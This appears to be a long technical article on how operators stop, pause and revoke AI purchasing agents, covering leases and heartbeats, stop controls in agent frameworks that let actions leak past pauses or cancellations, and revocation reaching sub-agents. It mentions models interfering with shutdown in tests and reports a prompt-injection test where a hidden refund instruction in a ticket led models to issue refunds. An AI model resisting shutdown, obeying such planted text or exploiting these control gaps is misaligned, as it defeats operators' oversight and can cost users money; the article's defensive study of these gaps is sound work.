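Under a hard stop, the operator kills the process at 14:00, sets the budget to zero and revokes the supplier login, but the payment stands. At 15:00 the seller asks whether a different colour will do. Nobody answers, and at 16:00 the seller ships the substitute. The next morning somebody notices the charge, gets a new login and sends the goods back, which costs $180 plus postage.

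Under a pause, the gateway refuses new purchases from 14:00, and by 14:05 a person has a list that shows the order, its reference number and the 16:00 deadline. If the purchase looks wrong, they cancel it and the seller refunds the full $1,200. If it looks ordinary, they keep it and answer the question about the colour. However, if the $1,200 came from a stablecoin wallet and the operator has destroyed the only key, the refund goes to a wallet that nobody can open.

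The pause saves $180 and some postage here, which is worthwhile if new spending is already off, but not if a faulty agent remains free to spend another $2,900. A hard stop would have worked equally well if someone with a separate login and a complete log had started work immediately afterwards. Most of the benefit comes from the list and the login, and an operator can arrange both before any emergency.

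### Relying on the thing being stopped

The main objection to an orderly pause is that it depends on the agent it is supposed to stop. An agent under an attacker's control can leave a payment off its list, or present a new purchase as work it has to finish. Some models have interfered with shutdown mechanisms in tests. Ordinary faults can also prevent an orderly pause. A program stuck in a loop never reaches the step where it would save its state, and researchers have found agent frameworks in which cancelled work continues.

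This is a convincing argument against letting an agent run its own pause. Supporters respond by moving the whole procedure outside the agent. The gateway rejects new work, the log supplies the list, and a controller with its own credentials cancels and compensates. The agent's explanation may help someone understand a log entry, but no step depends on it.

Zhu and Wang designed a coordinator of this kind. It first withdraws the authority the agent was working under, so that nobody can issue new credentials from it. Each provider then installs a fence, a check at the commit point that rejects any action still relying on the old authority. The coordinator must establish that each piece of work has ended, committed before the fence went up, or is continuing under another authority that is still valid. The last case allows a shared sub-agent to keep working for another department.

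The coordinator also has to match messages sent against messages received, because two services can each accurately report that they have nothing outstanding while a message is travelling between them. If the coordinator cannot establish what happened to an item, the result is "indeterminate", and a timeout never changes that to a success. In Zhu and Wang's small test suite, which involved no real providers, an already scheduled action still went through after cancellation alone and after withdrawal of authority without fences. The action failed when the tests used both withdrawal and fences.

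The design requires a lot of work from providers, and a supplier that takes orders by e-mail will not install a fence. Orders with such a supplier stay indeterminate until a person phones the supplier. The controller is also a target for attackers. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant, only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. Its makers had built it to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. A controller that can pay suppliers and cancel orders needs at least as much protection as the agent.

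A pause therefore needs a time limit, followed by a hard stop if it runs over. If the controller has not finished by 14:30, for example, the operator revokes its credentials too, and people settle the remaining items by telephone. The limit should be a few minutes when an attacker may be in control, but it can be an hour or more when the only sign of trouble is an unusual bill.

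## The case for authority that expires unless renewed

A stop command may not reach every system it needs to. When the operator stops the purchasing agent at 14:00, the wallet provider's control panel may be down, or the sub-agent with the $300 task may be running on a machine nobody can reach. In either case, an agent keeps authority the operator meant to remove. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, describes revocation as largely unsolved where agents pass authority to one another, because nobody can guarantee that a withdrawal reaches every agent in the chain in time.

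Supporters of expiring authority would change the default so that an agent may act only for a short term, which a controller outside the agent has to keep extending. If an extension doesn't arrive, for whatever reason, the authority ends automatically.

### How a lease works

In 1989, the computer scientists Cary Gray and David Cheriton described leases for networks in which many computers keep copies of a shared file. The server lent each copy for a fixed term. If a computer holding a copy crashed or lost its connection, the server could still safely change the file once the term had run out.

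For the purchasing agent, a five-minute lease could work like this:

1. At 14:00 the controller tells the gateway that the agent may buy until 14:05.
2. The gateway checks each purchase against its own clock and refuses any that arrives later.
3. Before 14:05 the controller sends a heartbeat, a regular message showing that it is still live, and the gateway sets a new deadline five minutes ahead.
4. To stop the agent, the operator makes the controller stop sending heartbeats. An explicit revocation, sent at the same time, works sooner if it arrives.

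Like a lease, a dead-man's switch takes effect when an expected signal stops arriving. It is named after the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go. The switch triggers an action, such as cancelling open orders, whereas an expired lease only blocks new ones.

It matters who sends the heartbeats. If the agent renews its own lease, an attacker who controls the agent can renew it forever.

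| What fails | With a stop command alone | With a lease |
|---|---|---|
| The controller crashes | Nobody can send the command, and the agent keeps buying | Heartbeats cease, and the agent loses its authority within one term |
| The agent crashes | Its credentials stay valid, and a thief could use them | The same, unless the controller notices and stops renewing |
| The network between controller and gateway fails | The command never arrives | The lease runs out, even if the agent was working properly |
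| The network between agent and gateway fails | The agent cannot buy until the link returns | The same, and the lease may have ended by then |
| The gateway's clock runs slow | No effect | The lease lasts too long |

### Timed cancellation on trading venues

Cryptocurrency exchanges already run switches of this kind. With Kraken's *cancel after* command, a customer's trading program sends a timeout in seconds, which starts a countdown in the exchange's trading engine. Each new request resets the countdown. If it reaches zero, Kraken cancels every open order in the account. Kraken recommends sending a request every 15 to 30 seconds with a 60-second timeout, so the orders survive one to three missed requests. For futures, Kraken's *Dead man's switch* page recommends a request every 15 to 20 seconds so that orders stay in place through a brief network failure but not through a breakdown. BitMEX's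 *Cancel All Of Your Order(s) After a Specified Timeout* gives an example with a request every 15 seconds and a 60-second timeout.

Stock and futures exchanges monitor the connection. Under Cboe's *Automatic Cancel on Disconnect or Malfunction*, the exchange cancels a member's open orders after two heartbeat intervals without a message. The shortest interval is five seconds, so orders can be cancelled after ten seconds of silence. CME Group's *Cancel on Disconnect* is on by default for new users, who must re-enter cancelled orders themselves. TMX's *Cancel on Disconnect* also blocks new orders from the affected session. Kraken's timer, by contrast, switches off after it fires, so any new orders are unprotected until the program starts another countdown.

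CME Group and TMX both exempt orders that the customer has marked to stay open until cancelled or until a set date. An operator might want a similar exception for a purchasing agent, for example to keep a regular delivery going through a short outage.

These switches protect a trader whose connection fails, but they do little about a faulty program that stays connected. Knight Capital's software sent orders throughout its 45-minute malfunction, and a timer that the same software kept resetting would never have run out.

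### Heartbeats for sub-agents

Sub-agents are hard to stop by command because one parent agent may have started dozens of them on different machines. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, a 2026 paper by Deochake of the security company SentinelOne, proposes tying sub-agents' credentials to the parent.

The parent signs a heartbeat every ten seconds, using a key kept for that purpose. When a sub-agent wants to use a service, the service sends it a random number as a challenge. The sub-agent signs the number together with the latest heartbeat and returns both. The service, or verifier, then checks that:

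- the heartbeat is recent;
- the parent signed it;
- the sub-agent's credential names that parent;
- the sub-agent signed the challenge.

The verifier needs only its own clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key, so it can do all this with no connection to the operator.

Deochake proves a limit on how long a sub-agent can survive its parent:

longest survival ≤ maximum heartbeat age + heartbeat interval + clock difference

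With the recommended settings, a verifier can keep accepting a dead parent's last heartbeat for up to 30 + 10 = 40 seconds, plus any difference between their clocks. The extra 10 seconds are needed because each heartbeat carries the number of a ten-second slot, not an exact time. The verifier accepts the current slot and the three before it, so if the parent dies just after a slot begins, its last heartbeat is valid for the rest of that slot and three more.

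In tests with these settings, the longest survival was 39.2 seconds. In another test, with three levels of agents and an eight-second limit, the verifier first refused the lowest agent slightly late, at 8.16 seconds.

Deochake also ran agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in a sandbox. Five workers called tools continuously while Deochake killed the agent that had started them. With ordinary one-hour tokens, the workers made 175 more calls in the 44.7 seconds before the measurement ended, when the tokens still had almost an hour left. With heartbeats, they made 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. When Deochake told a worker to ignore authentication errors, it kept trying, and the verifier refused all ten attempts. In a tree of 49 agents on four levels, killing the top agent cut off the other 48 within 16 seconds.

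Deochake emphasizes a 90-fold reduction in survival time compared with one-hour tokens. The reduction is 7.5-fold compared with five-minute certificates, which some companies already use. Also, 48 calls in 12 seconds is a lot if each call is a payment.

The limit also depends on several assumptions. The verifier must have obtained the parent's public key before the network failed. If the verifier's clock runs 30 seconds slow, survival can reach 70 seconds, although ordinary internet time synchronisation keeps clocks within about a tenth of a second. Above all, the parent's heartbeat key must stay secret, and Deochake would keep it in secure hardware. A thief could keep making valid heartbeats indefinitely, and the operator would have to tell every verifier to stop trusting the key, which brings back the problem of lost messages.

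Stopping only one sub-agent is harder. Deochake has the parent withhold heartbeats from that sub-agent, but all the parent's sub-agents use the same heartbeat, so another one could pass it a copy.

A stricter design allows no survival time. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that checks a central record at the moment of each action. If a crash or network failure makes the record unavailable, the system refuses or holds the action. This closes the 40-second gap, but even a brief loss of contact with the record interrupts every agent.

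### Expiry in payment mandates

AP2 recommends the shortest workable expiry for an open mandate. Its samples use an hour (3,600 seconds), which suits a shopping trip, but other tasks take longer. One of AP2's examples is an instruction to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100, which could take weeks. Another allows one payment a month for up to twelve payments, so that mandate has to last most of a year. For such tasks, even the shortest workable expiry gives little protection in an emergency.

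Unlike a lease, an AP2 mandate also can't be extended by a heartbeat. When it expires, the agent needs a new one, which requires the user's consent. With five-minute mandates, a user would have to consent 288 times a day. An operator could instead let the mandate last as long as the task and put a short lease on something else that every purchase needs, such as use of the agent's signing key.

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes the Mandato gateway, which sits between an agent and its tools and checks each call against a signed mandate. The gateway also keeps a list of mandates that their issuers have revoked, and this list expires. If it is older than a set bound, the gateway refuses every call, because the list may be missing recent revocations.

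Suppose the gateway refuses all requests once its last update is five minutes old, and that update arrived at 13:58. The operator revokes the purchasing agent's mandate at 14:00, but the network is down, so the agent can keep buying until 14:03. An attacker who blocks the updates therefore gains at most five minutes. But a fault in the update service also stops every other agent behind the gateway.

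Mandato also rejects any sub-agent mandate that would outlast its parent mandate, so delegation cannot extend a deadline. Racioppi is still building the system and has no test results yet.

### The price of a short lease

A short lease limits losses but causes more false stops, in which an agent loses its authority only because a renewal went missing.

Suppose a faulty agent spends $50 a minute. After the last renewal, it can spend the smaller of its remaining budget and $50 times the length of the lease in minutes. That is $3,000 for a 60-minute lease and $250 for a five-minute one. (The purchasing agent has $2,900 left at 14:00, so its budget would run out two minutes before the longer lease.)

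Suppose that each renewal fails one time in a thousand, independently of the others. A five-minute lease needs 288 renewals a day, which gives about one false stop every three and a half days. If the operator tolerates two missed renewals, a false stop requires three failures in a row, which has a one-in-a-billion chance each time and would happen about once in 9,500 years. But the lease then lasts 15 minutes, so exposure rises to $750.

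| Lease | Renewed every | Exposure | False stops per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 60 minutes | $3,000 | 0.024 |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | $250 | 0.29 |
| 15 minutes | 5 minutes | $750 | Almost none |
| 5 minutes | 1 minute | $250 | Almost none |

Frequent renewal, as in the last row, helps when occasional messages are lost. But the calculation assumes that failures are independent, and attempts a minute apart usually use the same server and network. If that server is down for ten minutes, all the renewals fail together, and so do those of every other agent that depends on it. If a company had 200 agents on one controller, all 200 would stop within minutes of each other, some of them halfway through a booking.

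The length of the lease then depends mainly on how long an outage the agent must survive. An agent that renews every five minutes needs a lease of at least 25 minutes to be sure of surviving 20 minutes without contact, because its last renewal may have come just under five minutes before the outage began. With a 25-minute lease, the exposure is $1,250.

A simulation by Deochake shows that a calculation assuming heartbeats are lost independently can greatly underestimate how often verifiers refuse legitimate attempts. When the network dropped one heartbeat in ten at random, verifiers refused 0.15% of legitimate attempts. Deochake then had 100 agents pass heartbeats to one another. When each agent forwarded to three others, no heartbeat ever reached about 11% of them, and the refusal rate was 10.8%. Forwarding to five others removed the problem.

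Sending the same heartbeats by two separate routes also makes a false stop less likely. Adding a second controller that can renew leases on its own is riskier, because an operator who wants to stop the agent then has to keep both controllers from renewing its lease.

### Limiting what an agent can do within one lease

An agent that spends an average of $50 a minute may spend in bursts. If nothing else limits it, it could spend its remaining $2,900 in the first few seconds of a five-minute lease. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* makes this point about fast agents in general and recommends capping the number of operations each credential allows, so that the possible damage no longer depends on speed. Similarly, a spending cap of $250 per lease would limit the possible loss however fast the agent spends.

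*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) tests caps on the number of operations each credential allows. It uses simulations, including one with ten agents, a compromised payment agent and authority delegated through three levels. Even the fastest method of revocation let about 15 operations through while the revocation was spreading. No credential exceeded its own cap, but an operator has to add up the caps of all the credentials to find the maximum total.

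Agents can exceed a cap when their authority is renewed or divided. In an example from Zhu and Wang, an agent that may spend 100 units produces two successors, and a system that checks each one separately gives both the full allowance, so together they can spend 200. Renewal can have a similar effect if every new lease comes with a fresh budget, so the system has to keep the running total outside the lease.

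The exposure figures also leave out losses that occur before anyone notices a fault. A lease starts to count down only when the controller stops renewing it, so at $50 a minute, a fault that nobody notices for 40 minutes costs $2,000 before the lease has any effect.

### When authority runs out halfway through a task

Like a hard stop, an expiring lease can interrupt an agent after it has booked a flight but before it has booked the hotel, and this may happen when nobody has decided to stop anything. Part of the remedy is to give a longer lease, perhaps several hours, to the separate controller that cancels orders and collects refunds in an orderly pause. The gateway can also refuse to start a multi-step booking when too little time remains on the lease to finish it.

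A lease works best as a backup to a stop command. If the operator's revocation gets through, the agent can't make new purchases after that. If it doesn't, and the controller has stopped renewing the agent's authority, a five-minute lease with a $250 cap limits new spending to $250.

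## Do stop controls in agent software hold?

Most developers build an agent's harness from a framework, a library that supplies the loop, the tool handling and usually some way to pause, cancel or time out a run. An operator in a hurry is likely to try those controls first because they are already there.

Khan tested them in July 2026, in the same study that produced the gateway described earlier. *Stop Means Stop* checks four promises:

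1. While a run waits for a person's approval, no action that needs approval takes place.
2. A rejected action never takes place.
3. When a paused run resumes, each action takes place at most once.
4. Once the software has reported a cancellation or timeout, nothing more from that run takes effect.

No framework formally guarantees these. Khan infers them from the controls' names and the makers' descriptions. LangChain describes the pause in its LangGraph framework as a way to "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input". A reader could easily take this to mean that everything stops. Khan calls the results a mismatch between what operators would assume and what the software does, and leaves it to the maintainers to decide which are bugs.

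Each test was a tiny program with one stop control and a stand-in action that added a line to a log. None used a language model. Khan decided beforehand which log entries would count as a failure, so every test either passed or failed.

| Framework and version | Parallel action runs during a pause | Action repeats on resume | Action lands after cancellation | Action lands despite a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
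| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes, for some tools | Yes |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows (core 0.14.23) | Yes | No | Yes, for some tools | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Yes | No | Yes, for some tools | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Yes | No | Yes, for some tools | No |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | Has no approval gate | Not tested | Yes | Yes, and the timeout is reported late |

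CrewAI prompted for human feedback only after a tool had run, so it had no approval gate to test. The other five failed the first test.

### A pause that stops one branch

Suppose the purchasing agent's model generates two requests in one reply: the $400 order, which needs approval, and a $60 courier booking to collect the goods, which has no approval gate of its own. The framework starts both branches together.

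1. The order branch reaches the approval gate, and the framework suspends it.
2. The courier branch has no gate, so it pays the $60.
3. The framework reports that the run has paused and shows the operator the order.
4. The operator rejects the order, and the company has a courier coming to collect nothing.

The second branch runs in parallel and finishes before the framework prompts the operator for a decision, so a quicker response could not have stopped it. Khan varied the pause in LangGraph from zero to two seconds, and the parallel action went through in all 20 trials at every setting.

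LangGraph works in rounds, running everything scheduled for one round together before it starts the next. When Khan tested 1,000 randomly generated workflows, the leak was limited to the round in which the pause occurred. All 577 parallel actions in that round went ahead, but none of the 331 due in later rounds did, nor did any of the 363 actions that came after the approval gate on its own path.

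Someone else has reported the same behaviour in a later release, version 1.2.9. In the LangChain forum thread *How to partially stop the langgraph workflow*, MSJavaScript asked how to pause one part of a program while the rest carried on. A reply described a test in which a two-step branch ran beside a paused one. The branch's first step ran during the pause, and its second waited until the run resumed.

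Whether this breaks a promise is debatable. In the thread *Interrupt parallel branch execution*, another forum user, gui, wanted a failed safety check to halt an agent working in parallel. The answer was that LangGraph's pause never cancels a neighbouring branch. To stop the agent, the check has to raise an error, which makes the framework cancel the other branches. Even then, the agent keeps working until the check has finished.

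A simpler remedy for the courier booking is to require approval for it too. The approval layer in LangChain's *human in the loop* guide checks each tool call against a policy before any tool runs, and pauses if one needs review. It combines multiple calls that need approval into a single request. If both calls are marked, neither should run before the operator decides. But this depends on the developer anticipating every action that matters. An operator who pauses an agent because something looks wrong probably wants the unmarked actions to stop as well.

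### Actions that happen twice

LangGraph resumes a paused step by running it again from the beginning. If the step charges a card and then pauses for an operator to approve shipping the goods, it charges the card once before the pause and again after the operator approves. Khan reproduced this in both the Python and JavaScript versions.

LangChain documents the behaviour and advises developers to put the charge after the pause, put it in a separate step, or make it idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect. The charge would be idempotent if, for example, the payment service recognised the reference number and ignored the second request. A developer can't easily have the step check whether it is running for the second time. Anthony asked for a way to do this in *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume* and was told that LangGraph has no supported one.

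LlamaIndex and the Microsoft and OpenAI frameworks passed this test because they save completed work and don't redo it. So the fault is avoidable, and an operator choosing a framework for an agent that spends money has good reason to ask whether the framework has it.

### Actions that outlive a cancellation or a timeout

Joshi's interrupted command ran to its end after the program had reported it aborted, and this is typical. In all five Python frameworks, Khan cancelled a run while a tool was working on a separate thread, a strand of execution that the main program can't forcibly end. The program requesting the cancellation received confirmation that the cancellation had succeeded, but the tool's action went through afterwards.

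Whether cancellation works depends on how the tool is written. After Khan rewrote the tool as a coroutine, a function that regularly hands control back to the main program, cancellation worked in the three Python frameworks where Khan tried it. It still failed in the JavaScript version, because JavaScript has no way to interrupt such code. An operator pressing "cancel" is unlikely to know which kind of tool is running.

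Timeouts varied more:

- LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan used the programming language's own. The program reported a timeout, and the action landed later. LangGraph.js also let the action land late.
- CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the deadline until the action had gone through, and only then reported the timeout.
- OpenAI's framework cancelled coroutines properly and refused to set a time limit on any tool it could not cancel.
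- LlamaIndex passed.

A late action is especially a problem with payments, because the natural response to a timeout is to try again. If the first $900 payment is still on its way, the retry brings the total to $1,800.

Sturdier software solves only part of the problem. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, an engine that records each completed step so that long-running programs can survive crashes. Temporal didn't repeat actions when it resumed, but parallel actions still ran during a pause, and some took effect after a cancellation or timeout. Temporal's makers don't claim otherwise. A tool that sent Temporal regular heartbeats did stop when cancelled, because the engine delivers the cancellation in its reply to a heartbeat.

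### How often this would happen

The parallel-branch failure can occur only when the model requests a consequential action and something else in the same reply. Khan gave five models ten tasks, 100 times each, with one consequential tool and two that only looked things up. GPT-4o made such combined requests in 14% of runs, the highest overall rate, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 4%. A few tasks accounted for most of these requests. On one clean-up task, GPT-4o's rate was 75%.

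Khan then connected four models to LangGraph and ran them on three of the tasks that had produced such plans, for a total of 1,200 runs. In 215 of those runs, the consequential action happened during the approval pause.

| Model | Runs | Action took place during the pause |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 300 | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 300 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 300 | 26 |
| DeepSeek | 300 | 0 |

Khan's 215 runs measure how often these models make plans that allow a leak when given tasks chosen as likely to cause one. The test program always put the approval pause on one branch and the consequential action on the other, so once a model had produced such a plan, the leak was close to certain, as Khan acknowledges. The results therefore don't show that 18% of approval pauses leak.

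The pattern did not appear in more realistic work on τ-bench, a benchmark in which a model handles simulated customer-service requests for a shop and an airline. Khan recorded 431 turns in which GPT-4o or Claude used tools. Of these, 71 included a consequential action, and none of them combined it with a lookup. The models generally looked things up in parallel and then acted one step at a time.

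Requesting one consequential action at a time is a habit of the models that the frameworks don't enforce. GPT-4o requested two or more at once in 9 of the 52 turns in which it requested any. The benchmark's own agent discards everything after the first request in a turn, so the extra actions never ran. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying the team, it requested both together in all 500 runs. In τ-bench itself, 39% of the shop tasks and 30% of the airline tasks need at least two consequential actions.

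An attacker can also induce a plan that lets an action run during a pause. Khan hid an instruction to issue a refund in a customer's support ticket and tested the ticket 100 times on each of four models. GPT-4o requested the refund alongside harmless lookups 95 times, Llama 19 times, Claude 7 times and Gemini 3.5 Flash never. All 121 refunds went out during the pause, although the test program had again put the approval on a different branch.

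These rates will soon be out of date, because newer models may plan differently. Other researchers testing agents this autumn were already using GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The results in the first table don't depend on the model.

### Thirteen reports from users

Khan searched the frameworks' public bug trackers and found 13 reports by other people of stop controls failing in LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Six describe work that ran again after a pause, and two describe cancelled work that kept going. In the other five, the framework mishandled the answers when several branches paused at once.

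The 13 reports are good evidence that repeated work and failed cancellations happen outside a laboratory. They can't show how often, because nobody knows how many runs went well and LangGraph's tracker is much larger than the others. None of them describes an action going ahead on another branch while a person was deciding, so for now the evidence that this happens comes only from tests. Khan suggests that operators may not notice when it does, which is plausible, since someone who has just rejected an order has little reason to check for a courier.

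### The proposed repair

Khan argues that a framework has only three options when an approval pause and another action fall in the same step. It can make the other action wait, which gives up the speed of working in parallel. It can let the action through, or it can check each action individually just before the commit point. Khan's gateway, SoundGate, takes the third option and runs the checks in a separate program, so that a fault in the framework's scheduling can't affect them.

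Before a tool acts, it sends the gateway the name of the run, a key that identifies the action, and a note of whether the action needs approval. The gateway then applies these rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gateway has already released this action, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected this action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
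5. Otherwise, release it.

The second rule works only if the key stays the same when the action is repeated, as "refund for order 1182" would. A random number generated at each attempt would not work, because the gateway would treat every repeat as a new action.

With the gateway in place, none of the 1,200 live runs leaked, and the gateway blocked every failure Khan had found in the six frameworks. But the comparison slightly overstates its advantage. Under the fourth and fifth rules, the gateway holds only actions marked as needing approval, so it would release the unmarked courier booking just as LangGraph did. Khan marked the parallel action in the repaired tests, and LangChain's approval layer should hold a marked call too. The gateway has a clearer advantage in the other cases, because cancelling a run at the gateway blocks all its later actions, marked or not, even if they come from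 a thread that nobody can stop.

#### Complete coverage

The gateway can't check a tool that bypasses it. Connecting a tool takes only 22 lines of Python, but a company also has to find every tool that can affect the outside world.

Khan addresses this by having the operating system block every network connection except the one to the gateway. A forgotten tool then fails with an error the first time someone uses it, which is inconvenient but safe. Blocking the network doesn't stop a tool that acts by writing to a shared file, so Khan also built and tested a further restriction for that case.

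#### Cost and verification

To test whether the gateway disrupted ordinary work, Khan ran 20 τ-bench conversations with it and 20 without, approving every action immediately. The gateway released all 20 consequential actions. The median delay was the roughly one millisecond mentioned earlier, and the longest was 3.3 milliseconds. Saving each decision to disk, which preserves refusals after a crash, takes roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds. The larger drawback is that all actions stop whenever the gateway is down.

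Khan also proved mathematically that, for any number of runs, the gateway's rules prevent it from releasing the same action twice, releasing a rejected action or releasing anything from a cancelled run. The proofs apply to a model of the rules, so Khan compared the model with the actual program over 12 million random operations and found no differences. This work uncovered two bugs in earlier versions, one of which could have released an action twice.

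The proofs do not cover the operating system, the code that connects each tool, or an optional version that runs on several machines. They also do not cover whether the person approving an order makes a sensible decision.

### How far to trust the study

Khan, an independent researcher, carried out the whole study alone, both measuring the fault and building the repair. The test setup therefore deserves a close look, and its weakest point is the placement of the approval pause in the live runs. But Khan would find it hard to slant the basic results, because a sceptical developer can run the tests in an afternoon. The test programs are small, need no paid model and come with their logs.

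Other sources support much of the study. LangChain's own instructions confirm the repeated steps, and the two forum threads confirm what happens to parallel branches. For cancellation, *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) used the frameworks' documentation and code to survey the stop controls in later releases. It reports that cancelling a run in OpenAI's framework (now version 0.24.0) still doesn't stop tools that are not coroutines, and that in LangGraph 1.2.16 a tool call may already have started when the run is cancelled.

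Several of the frameworks have released new versions since July, but the general problem remains. According to Zhan and colleagues, developers using CrewAI 1.15.28 can add a check that runs before each tool call, but an unexpected error in the check lets the call through. That version has no command to stop a run. In LangGraph, an issue that a maintainer had opened about handling several pauses at once was partly fixed but still open in July. Khan also reported that a crash at the wrong moment can make LangGraph repeat a completed step. Several developers reproduced this fault, and three fixes were then proposed. The frameworks' makers do not seem to have replied publicly to the study as a whole.

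Khan tested only open-source frameworks, because a researcher can't place test programs inside a closed service. A company that rents a hosted agent has to ask the provider how a pause affects parallel actions, or test this with harmless actions.

### Consequences for hard stops and pauses

An operator who wants a hard stop at 14:00 should first cut off spending at the wallet provider, card issuer or gateway, then cancel the run, rather than rely on the framework's cancel command alone. If the agent was in the middle of a purchase, the provider's records, not the framework's message, will show whether it went through.

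Cancelling is still worthwhile, because it stops work that has not started. Zhan and colleagues tested this in LangGraph with teams of seven agents, one of which had produced faulty data that others might already have read. In all 18 runs, cancelling the run when the alarm sounded prevented every later action based on the faulty data, but it typically also discarded all the sound work in progress. A gentler control, which blocked the fault and let the run resume, succeeded in only 6 of 18 runs.

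Returning the run to a saved point from before the fault also prevented the harmful actions. But LangGraph then re-ran 111 tasks and repeated 25 actions in the outside world, which could mean duplicate orders if the agent buys things.

An orderly pause raises more concerns because it begins by refusing new work and ends with a restart. A framework's pause does not reliably refuse new work, so the gateway has to. Before the restart, somebody should compare the log with the providers' records and check that any step about to run again won't repeat a purchase. LangChain adds that after a long pause the program should look up prices and stock again before it acts.

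Some frameworks are starting to offer a choice between the two kinds of stop. CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start* describes how to cancel an agent in Eino, a framework that Khan did not test. The agent can be cancelled at once, after the model's current reply, or after the current tool calls finish. If it doesn't reach the chosen point in time, Eino cancels it immediately. This is the same as a pause with a time limit, although the immediate cancellation may well have the same trouble with tools that can't be interrupted.

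An operator can check any of this before an emergency by giving the agent a tool that waits ten seconds and then writes a line to a file. The operator cancels the run after five seconds and checks after fifteen whether the line was written. Running the same tool in parallel with an approval request shows whether a pause covers both branches. The tests are worth repeating after every update.

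## Does a revocation reach every service and sub-agent?

At 14:00, the operator revokes the purchasing agent's credential while its sub-agent is partway through a $300 task, using a separate credential. The sub-agent may continue, either because its credential doesn't depend on the revoked one, or because it does but the services that accept it haven't yet received the revocation.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists this among the hazards of letting agents start other agents. A sub-agent can be as powerful as the agent the operator stopped. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports that in all 45 test runs of coding agents, a sub-agent could write files outside its workspace whenever its parent could.

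### Where the sub-agent's credential comes from

Many services use OAuth, a family of standards under which an authorisation server issues tokens. One of these standards, the IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, lets a program exchange one token for another, perhaps with narrower powers. An agent can use it to get a token for a sub-agent. *ResidualAuth* (2026) points out that the standard does not require a lasting link between the two tokens. Whether revoking the first also disables the second therefore depends on the server's configuration.

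Revocation is harder when the chain of delegation is longer. If one agent delegates to a second and the second to a third, no production-ready standard lets every service trace the authority back to the person who granted it, according to *AI Identity* (2026). Agents can also pass some tokens to each other without contacting the server. Zhu and Wang's paper on self-modifying agents notes that a revocation sent while one sub-agent is offline may therefore miss a stored permission that another sub-agent presents later.

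Two proposals address this gap. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a system in which revoking a credential invalidates every credential derived from it, so nobody has to send each sub-agent a separate instruction. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a draft standard, would let a security tool ask an authorisation server to revoke all of a user's tokens with one request. That should revoke the sub-agent's token if it came from the same server and user account, even if it isn't linked to the main agent's token. It would also interrupt everything else running under that account.

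### Six stages from the order to the result

Even a correctly linked revocation still has to reach every service and sub-agent. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defined the usual way to ask a server to cancel a token. Lodderstedt's final draft of that standard says that invalidation is immediate, but that in practice some servers may know about it while others do not.

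*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides a revocation's path into six stages. In its design, the issuer of the authority sends messages to receivers, and each receiver passes them to a group of gateways.

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0, recorded | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1, queued | The issuer's software has saved a signed message for sending |
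| C2, acknowledged | The receiving side has confirmed delivery |
| C3, stored | A receiver has verified the message and saved it |
| C4, enforced | Every assigned gateway has saved an instruction to refuse the agent and returned a receipt |
| C5, prevented | No forbidden action through those gateways has taken effect during a stated period |

Liu and colleagues prove that evidence from the first four stages, C0 to C3, cannot show that the agent's actions have stopped. Two cases can have identical records up to C3. In one, every gateway installs the refusal and blocks the sub-agent's $300 purchase. In the other, a receiver stores the message but fails to pass it on, so one gateway keeps its old permission and the purchase goes through. Software that has only the records up to C3 must give the same answer in both cases, so it either wrongly reports the second as complete or fails to certify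 the first.

An operator can solve this by collecting evidence from the gateways and from the places where actions take effect, or by relying on a stronger guarantee, such as gateways that refuse all requests when updates stop arriving. "Revoked" on a dashboard could refer to any of the six stages, so the operator should find out which one before an emergency.

### A stored message and four open gateways

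To test this, Liu and colleagues set up 16 cloud machines, eight of them gateways. Keycloak, an open-source login server, sent the revocations. Receiver A served four gateways and receiver B served the other four. The researchers then blocked only the connection from receiver B to its gateways.

In each round, a test program attempted 225 calls, each meant to create a file or a database row. Under normal delivery, the gateways refused all 225. With the connection blocked, receiver B still acknowledged and stored the revocation, but its four gateways admitted all 112 calls assigned to them, and all 112 took effect. When the researchers restored the connection, the gateways again refused every call. The counts were the same in all 30 rounds, and in 30 more on a second set of 16 machines.

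The layout fixed that share at 49.78% in advance, because receiver B's gateways handled 112 of the 225 calls, so it is not an estimate of how often revocations fail in ordinary use. The 60 rounds were identical, so they are not 60 independent pieces of evidence. They do establish where the fault lies, because the results changed when the researchers changed only one connection.

A second test used a live agent that could react to a refusal. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small and now old model, and attempted ten file and database tasks from a public benchmark, twice under each condition. After the first tool call, the test software revoked the agent's session and waited for both receivers to store the message before letting the agent continue.

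| | Normal delivery | Gateways cut off from the receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 20 |
| Runs in which the agent made later calls | 17 | 18 |
| Later calls | 31 | 344 |
| Calls allowed | 0 | 344 |
| Effects on files or the database | 0 | 145 |

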